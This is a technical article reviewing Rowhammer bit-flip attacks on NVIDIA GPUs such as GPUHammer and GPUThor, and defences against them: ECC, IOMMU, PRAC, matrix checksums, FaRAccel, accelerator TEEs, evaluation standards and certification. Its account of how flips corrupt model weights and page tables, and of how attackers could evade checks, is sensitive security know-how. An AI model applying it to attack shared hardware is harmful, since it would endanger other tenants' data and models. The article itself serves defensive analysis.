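These results are reassuring but not conclusive. The researchers tested only 1 GB of memory on each card, using patterns developed for other GPUs. Different chips may need a different attack, and chips of the same type can vary. According to the GPUHammer website, large-scale testing is difficult because GPU memory is soldered in.

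Most data-centre GPUs use HBM. GPUHammer found no bit flips on an A100 with HBM2e, but earlier tests with FPGA equipment flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, so HBM is not physically immune. Nobody has shown that a program running on a GPU can flip bits in HBM, which would require activating rows fast enough and evading the chip's defences.

The evidence for GDDR7 is even weaker. The Next Web reports that the researchers found no bit flips on it, but none of the cards on their list of tested cards uses GDDR7.

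HBM3 and GDDR7 chips have an additional layer of ECC on the memory die. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards with on-die ECC enable it automatically. The Hacker News (2025) concluded that the H100 and RTX 5090 were "not affected". The GPUHammer paper had concluded only that on-die ECC would make attacks harder. This is the safer conclusion, because researchers have already defeated on-die ECC in DDR5.

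### NVIDIA's revised advice

NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, a few days before GPUThor became public. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a network that pools research computing, NVIDIA advises owners to enable both ECC and the IOMMU, monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and review how users share GPUs. NVIDIA also recommends data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem, and OSG says ECC "should not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself".

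NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. This is true of the attack that used detected errors, but the attack that used the silent error succeeded with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU also does not protect another user's data in the GPU's own memory.

Operators could detect an attack by monitoring for a sudden rise in corrected errors. However, Lin and colleagues found that the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. Operators would need to respond before that point.

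### Stronger codes, activation counts and isolation

A stronger code could correct or detect more flips in each block. If flips were scattered randomly at the A5000's rate, the expected number of blocks with four flips would be about 0.07 across the whole 24 GB card, so detecting every triple flip would help a great deal. But with ten times as many flips, blocks with four would be 10,000 times as common. The existing ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory, and a stronger code would probably need more. A MAC would detect almost any combination of flips, but it would add the extra memory traffic described earlier.

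Another approach is to prevent the flips. With Per-Row Activation Counting (PRAC), the memory counts each row's activations, so an attacker can't hide one row's activity among others as easily as with TRR. The chip refreshes a row's neighbours before its count becomes dangerous. On the A6000, it would have to do this well before 12,300 activations, because neighbours on both sides can disturb a row. The related Refresh Management (RFM) gives the chip extra time for protective refreshes when a bank is very active. Both need support in the memory hardware, so they can't protect the cards that GPUThor broke.

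The GPU would remove one of the two routes to a takeover if it stopped a program before the program could use data with a detected error, instead of 10 milliseconds later. Data-centre GPUs since the A100 can confine an error to the program that caused it, which prevents one user from crashing everyone else's work. Neither measure would help against a triple flip, because the GPU does not detect it.

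Memory isolation keeps one user's rows away from another's. NVIDIA's MIG feature gives each user separate memory channels, and its confidential mode assigns whole GPUs to one customer. Both should stop GPUHammer's attack on another tenant's model. They might not stop a program from corrupting its own page tables, which is how GPUBreach and GPUThor gain control. To prevent this, the driver could keep page tables far from any memory a user's program can access. Lin and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver initially separates them, but starts mixing page tables with user-accessible memory once the original area is full.

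### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum can detect altered weights without preventing the flips. Suppose a layer multiplies a matrix of weights, *A*, by a matrix of inputs, *B*. If 1ᵀ is a row of ones, 1ᵀ*A* is the sum of each column of *A*, and the following must hold:

(1ᵀ*A*)*B* = 1ᵀ(*AB*)

Let the rows of *A* be (1, 2) and (3, 4), and those of *B* be (5, 6) and (7, 8). The column sums of *A* are (4, 6), and multiplying them by *B* gives (62, 72). The product *AB* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), whose column sums are also (62, 72).

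Suppose a bit flip changes the 4 in *A* to 12. The second row of the product becomes (99, 114), and the column sums become (118, 136). These no longer match (62, 72), so the accelerator detects the error.

The accelerator must calculate 1ᵀ*A* before the attack and keep it somewhere safe, such as on the chip. If it calculated the checksum from corrupted weights, both sides of the comparison would contain the same error and still match. The check would also miss a change to *B* made before the multiplication, because both sides would use the changed *B*.

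The check needs little extra arithmetic. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows, it adds the equivalent of one more row, or about 0.02% more multiplications, plus the additions to sum the output. The two results rarely match exactly because of floating-point rounding, so the accelerator has to allow a small difference. The check should still catch the exponent flips that ruined the models in GPUHammer's tests.

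An attacker who knew about the check could look for two flips that cancel out, such as adding 8 to one weight and subtracting 8 from another in the same column. Replacing the ones in the checksum with secret random numbers would make this much harder. A more basic limit is that the checksum covers only the multiplication. GPUBreach could change the program's instructions, and if the check ran as ordinary GPU software, the attack might be able to remove it.

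Lin and colleagues suggest checksums as a defence that could work on GPUs, but do not test them.

### FaRAccel

Another group of defences tries to make each flip less harmful. Forget-and-Rewire (FaR) does this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It finds an important weight and a nearby connection whose input is almost always close to zero. It then copies the important weight to that connection and sends half of the original input through each copy. For an input *x* and weight *w*, the result is unchanged:

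*xw* = (*x*/2)*w* + (*x*/2)*w*

With FaR, an attacker who alters one copy affects only half of the input. Methods that search for the most damaging bit also rank the weight as less important. FaR reduces the success of such attacks by a factor of about 1.4 to 4.2 and lowers accuracy by less than 2%, but its Python software slows the model.

In *FaRAccel*, Nazari, Saber Latibari and colleagues (2025) moved this work into an FPGA accelerator. A small on-chip table sets whether each multiplier uses its normal weight, a copy already divided by two or three, or zero, so the multipliers can keep running at their usual speed. The table changes at most 15% of the inputs to each output, and the model needs no retraining.

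FaRAccel ran up to 15 times as fast as the software version of FaR. The software version is slow because it is written in Python and lacks the optimised code that standard layers use, so the figure does not mean that FaRAccel is 15 times as fast as an unprotected model on a GPU. Nazari and colleagues report that FaRAccel has the same resistance to attack as the original FaR.

Halving the effect of a flip may also not be enough. If an exponent flip turns 0.5 into 32,768, half of the error is still more than 16,000. FaR seems more useful against an attacker who can flip only a few carefully chosen bits than against one who can flip thousands.

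### Testing the alternatives

None of these alternatives has been tested on a GPU against a working GPUThor-style attack. RFM comes closest, because some GDDR6X chips use it and GPUThor caused no bit flips on the RTX 4090, which has GDDR6X memory. But Lin and colleagues offer RFM only as a possible explanation, and they did not develop a new attack for that memory. FaRAccel appeared before GPUThor, and it protects model weights, which would not have stopped GPUThor's attack on page tables.

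Some of the missing tests need no new chips. The researchers planned to release GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026, and NVIDIA's kernel driver is open source, so others could move the page tables on an A6000 and try the takeover again. They could also run a model with checksums under the same attack and count the harmful flips the checksums miss. Testing PRAC or a stronger error-correcting code on a GPU would require hardware that supports it, though engineers could first replay GPUThor's recorded flips in a simulator.

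## What a practical demonstration has to show

NVIDIA recommended ECC when researchers had published only one Rowhammer attack on its GPUs, and GPUThor later defeated ECC. Reviews of accelerator security help identify other defences with equally little evidence behind them.

### A review of 51 designs

In *SoK* (February 2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues compared 51 designs for accelerator TEEs, including sNPU, ccAI, SeDA and NVIDIA's H100. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of security review.) They searched Google Scholar for terms that name an accelerator and a TEE technology, and stopped at the 200th of more than 20,000 results because most later ones were irrelevant. They kept designs that use at least one TEE mechanism to protect an accelerator's work, and required academic papers to explain the defence in detail. They then followed citations to find more designs.

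The final list comes from leading conferences and large companies, so it probably represents the stronger work in the field. It leaves out defences that are not TEEs, such as masking, ECC and Trojan detection.

The designs differ in where they place the main controls. In 16, software or firmware on the processor controls the protection. In 31, the controls are in the accelerator or in hardware attached to it, such as ccAI's controller. The other four, sNPU and the support for trusted device assignment from Intel, AMD and Arm, split the controls between the two sides.

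Of the 51 designs, 42 rely on a processor's TEE, so a flaw in that TEE can undermine most of the field, as TEE.fail did for servers with NVIDIA GPUs. Forty-three designs protect only one kind of accelerator, so a good result on a GPU may not hold for an NPU with a different driver and memory system. Only 12 teams released their source code. To test any of the other 39 designs, an outsider would have to rebuild it from its description or get the code from its designers.

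Wang and colleagues found that 30 designs lack the memory encryption they would need against a physical attacker. They treat HBM as a minor risk but count separate memory chips that hold plaintext as exposed. The 30 include ccAI, which relies on a sealed chassis instead of memory encryption. A design is therefore counted if it lacks this one defence, whether or not anyone has broken it.

Attestation is even less common. The teams used 44 different accelerators, and 34 of these had no attestation. Only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had built a complete mechanism into any of them. Without attestation, a dishonest cloud operator could replace the accelerator with an imitation or load malicious firmware. However, the count partly reflects the equipment researchers had. Several of the 34 are NVIDIA gaming cards more than ten years old, and eight existed in the experiments only as simulations.

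Wang and colleagues also rate types of defence against 16 kinds of attack. They base the ratings on how each defence works, so a good rating means that a design should stop an attack, not that anyone has tried the attack on a prototype.

### The lack of a common platform

In 2025, Islam and colleagues reported that no comprehensive, standard platform existed for testing the security of AI accelerators. Existing tools mostly checked performance and general correctness. The researchers described each mitigation as a "point fix" for a known attack, and called for shared benchmarks, metrics and test procedures so that others could repeat experiments and compare results.

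Some pieces of such a platform now exist. Cadence's 2025 contest tested every team's Trojan detector on the same designs, so the scores are comparable. In April 2026, Hasan and colleagues published test code for access control in NVDLA, which could become one case in a larger benchmark. Each covers a single type of flaw, so a broader benchmark would also need cases for leftover data, replayed memory and power leakage. Each case should include a flawed design and a repaired one, to check that a test catches the flaw and accepts the repair.

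A fixed benchmark would make results easier to compare, but designers can tune a defence to the attacks it contains, so it could not replace people trying to break a particular design.

### Seven requirements

A convincing demonstration needs:

1. a clearly stated threat model
2. an attack that succeeds when the defence is off
3. the same attack failing when the defence is on
4. an adaptive attacker
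5. normal workloads that still give correct answers
6. the full costs, compared with a fair baseline
7. code, data and settings that let others repeat the test.

Without a clear threat model, people can disagree about whether a defence has failed, as they did over TEE.fail. The threat model should also list the trusted software. Wang and colleagues found that confidential computing accounts for 9,612 lines of NVIDIA's open-source driver, but a protected virtual machine has to trust the entire driver, which has about 1.4 million lines.

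A failed attack is weak evidence for a defence unless the same attack has been shown to work on the unprotected system. Suppose a program searches sNPU's scratchpad for another task's data and finds none. The labels may have blocked it, but the program may also have a bug, or the other task may have left nothing behind. The evidence for MIT's masked chip is stronger because the *t*-test detected leakage in the unprotected circuit. The protected and unprotected runs should also differ only in the defence. If the team changes the driver or the clock speed as well, it can't tell which change stopped the attack.

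If *n* independent attempts at an attack all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. WADJET's gate rejected all 12,600 altered jobs, so by this rule fewer than about one in 4,200 similar jobs would get through. The rule applies only to attempts that resemble those in the test, and a skilled attacker looks for ones that differ.

*BARE-AI* (2026) describes a monitor that measures statistics of each layer's output, such as the share of zeros, and uses a small neural network to recognise the effects of bit flips. The paper notes that existing defences often fail against targeted flips. Its own monitor needs to be tested against them too. An adaptive attacker who knows which statistics the monitor uses would look for flips that ruin the answer but keep those statistics normal, so a test with only ordinary flips would overstate the protection.

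A demonstration should include normal workloads, because a circuit that rejects every request would stop every attack but be useless. Such workloads are also needed to measure the harm from false alarms. *BARE-AI* includes a repair step that moves suspicious weights towards the layer's usual values, so a false alarm could damage a healthy model. The test should therefore check the model's answers as well as its speed, and run long enough to include restarts, heavy loads and recovery from errors.

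An unfair baseline can make a small improvement look large, as with the headline figures for SeDA's successor. A study can also leave out part of the overhead. If the processor and accelerator encrypt memory in blocks of different sizes, they have to re-encrypt data passing between them and agree on new MACs and version numbers. In simulations by Wang and colleagues of language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, this exchange added 48–73% to the computing time before the first token and 40–45% to the time for the rest of the answer.

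They list MGX and SeDA among the designs that would need this re-encryption, although the published slowdowns for both are very small. The simulation assumes each encryption and each MAC takes 40 clock cycles, and a real system might hide more of the delay. Even so, measuring the slowdown only on the accelerator's side could greatly underestimate the slowdown of the whole computer.

When researchers share their materials, others can correct such omissions. Xuan and colleagues gave a public link to SeDA's source code, which should make it easier to try another baseline or a larger language model. Outsiders can't recalculate a result if researchers publish only a percentage. Attack code needs more care because criminals can use it too, but a team can delay releasing it until hardware owners have had time to respond.

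### Three experiments kept apart

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* is a useful example of how to report a design that nobody can yet test at full size. In the proposed system, two servers compute together on data split between them. A protected module beside each GPU's cache checks the GPU's work and releases each result only after it passes.

The researchers could not add this module to a commercial GPU, so they used three experiments to answer different questions:

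| Experiment | What it can test | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Software on a real A100, with the module emulated | The GPU's share of the arithmetic and how long it takes | The module's speed or isolation |
| A quarter-size module on an FPGA at 250 MHz | Whether the circuit handles data in the right order and holds back unchecked results | The speed of the final chip |
| A simulation of the full module inside the GPU | Estimated running time | Whether a manufactured chip resists attack |

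A demonstration should report the FPGA and A100 timings separately, because a combined figure would describe a system that doesn't exist. For example, one preparatory step for Llama 2 7B takes about 105 seconds on the FPGA version and an estimated 7.18 seconds on the full-size module. Adding the FPGA time to the A100's would make the design look much slower than the estimate suggests. The 7.18-second figure comes from a simulation, so it should be labelled as an estimate.

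In the paper, the researchers prove that the protocol would accept a wrong value with probability at most about 2^-148, provided the module works correctly. They say that for a real deployment, a manufacturer would still have to show that the circuits match the design and that the module resists physical leakage, deliberate faults and attempts to restore an old state.

The researchers list 12 attacks and faults for testing the implementation, such as altering a GPU result or requesting an answer before the check. They state that no finite number of rejected forgeries could support a forgery probability like 2^-148. By the 3/*n* rule, even a 95% upper bound that low would require about 10^45 forgery attempts, all rejected.

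Their speed comparison also depends heavily on what the baseline includes. They estimate that the design runs BERT, a small language model, 11.4 times as fast as a rival protocol with comparable protection. The rival must send a large set of one-time keys for every query, and if the time for sending them is excluded, the estimate falls to 1.6 times. The researchers report both figures, so readers can use the one that fits their system. They also note that their design requires more trust in the hardware than the rival does.

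The evidence is weaker than this careful structure suggests. The researchers modelled the rival protocol for the comparison instead of running it. They also checked their own running times against a model fitted to an earlier study, whose results mixed measured GPU time with simulated hardware. They acknowledge that two published times for each network cannot determine the model's five parameters, so a good fit does not validate it.

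More seriously, the paper contradicts itself about whether the team has run the GPU test needed to calibrate an important factor in the running time. According to one passage the team has not run it, but others describe the GPU tests as complete. Raising the factor from 1.25 to 2 would increase BERT's running time from 3.83 to 5.39 seconds. The researchers plan to release their code when a journal accepts the paper, which would let others check the results.

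### From a small FPGA to a large chip

The share of an FPGA that a design uses is a poor guide to the share of a manufactured chip it would take up. The quarter-size version of the same module uses 61% of the FPGA's general-purpose logic, 45% of its memory blocks and 14% of its ready-made arithmetic blocks, but the researchers estimate that the full-size module would take up 0.046% of an A100. This is mainly because the GPU is vastly larger and has much denser circuits.

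A circuit that uses a small percentage of an FPGA's resources can also take up most of a design's area and power on a manufactured chip. The module uses 14% of the FPGA's arithmetic blocks, which probably do most of its multiplication. On the manufactured chip, the multiplier array would account for 61% of the area of the new circuits and 74% of their power.

Some defences also grow faster than the chip they protect. A design that stores a separate key for every pair of cores needs 45 keys for 10 cores but 8,646 for the 132 cores of an H100, or 192 times as many keys for about 13 times as many cores. If the keys added 1% to the area of the small chip, they would add nearly 15% to a larger one with cores of the same size. A single controller for the entire chip that added 1% to the small chip would add less than 0.1% to the larger one.

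Clock speed depends on the slowest path a signal has to take within one cycle. A cycle lasts 4 nanoseconds on the FPGA, which runs at 250 MHz, and 1.1 nanoseconds at 910 MHz, the speed planned for the full-size module. If a security check added 0.1 nanoseconds to the slowest path in each, the FPGA's clock would have to slow down by about 2% and the faster chip's by about 8%, however little area the check takes up. Designers can often avoid this by spreading the check over two cycles, which adds a short delay to each operation. They need to lay out the circuit for the real chip to find out whether the check would slow the clock or delay each operation.

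The 0.046% figure comes from using a scaling tool to convert area estimates for a 28 nm process to 7 nm. The tool shrank both logic and memory about 32-fold. Reducing every length and width to a quarter would shrink the area only 16-fold, and memory generally shrinks less than logic, so the exact percentage does not look sound. The conclusion that the module is small still looks sound, because it would take up only 1.5% of an A100 even at its original 28 nm size.

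### Certification

Formal certification meets some of the seven requirements better than most research papers do. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, has four security levels, and the higher levels require stronger physical protection. Accredited laboratories test a module within a defined boundary and check that it uses approved algorithms correctly. SeDA's related pads are not an approved way to use AES, so certification would probably have exposed that flaw.

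The certificate covers only what is inside the boundary, so a manufacturer could certify an encryption engine and then build it into an accelerator whose scratchpad leaks plaintext to the next user.

Common Criteria, an international scheme, can cover a wider range of products. The manufacturer usually writes a "security target" that lists the threats, the assumptions and the product's defences. Independent evaluators examine the design and try to attack it. They rate an attack by the time, expertise, equipment, access and knowledge of the product it requires, which is close to what Oesch and colleagues want from every security claim.

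The scheme's seven assurance levels indicate how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how many threats it can withstand. A product could reach a high level with a narrow security target, and an attack like TEE.fail would not count against the product if that target excluded physical access.

Neither scheme is designed to measure how much a defence slows a neural network, or to give outsiders the materials to repeat an attack. Certificates also apply to particular versions, so a firmware change may require another assessment. Certification is therefore more useful for a finished product than for a prototype that changes often.

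### DARPA's attempt to automate the choice

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded two relevant programmes. One, HACMS, used formal methods to harden the software of military systems. Fisher (2025) reported in a keynote that skilled red teams, who attack a system to test it, could not compromise the hardened platform. This is good evidence for combining formal methods with real attacks, but it concerns software rather than accelerator circuits.

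The other, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS), aimed to automate the choice of defences in chip design. When it announced the programme, DARPA (2019) said that a modern chip could take six to nine months to design, and twice as long if it had to be secure. Large companies could pay specialists to add defences by hand, but smaller ones often could not. AISS covered side channels, reverse engineering, supply-chain attacks and malicious hardware. Each chip would have one section for its main task and another for security.

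DARPA (2020) said that a designer would set limits for power, area, speed and security, and the tools would then generate the best design that met them. Synopsys (2020) announced that it would be a prime contractor in the four-year programme. In *Securing Chipset Design in DARPA's AISS Program*, Synopsys expected to cut the time from a chip's architecture to a hardened product from one year to one week.

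The approach depends on measuring security. Area and speed have standard units, but no single number covers resistance to power analysis, Trojans and reverse engineering. Even within power analysis, trace counts from different chips are hard to compare. If the tools relied on a poor measure, they could produce a chip that scored well but was easy to attack.

DARPA's programme page, *AISS*, still describes what the programme "aims" to do. It reports no finished chip, no measured saving in design time and no attack test, although the four-year programme should have ended by about mid-2024.
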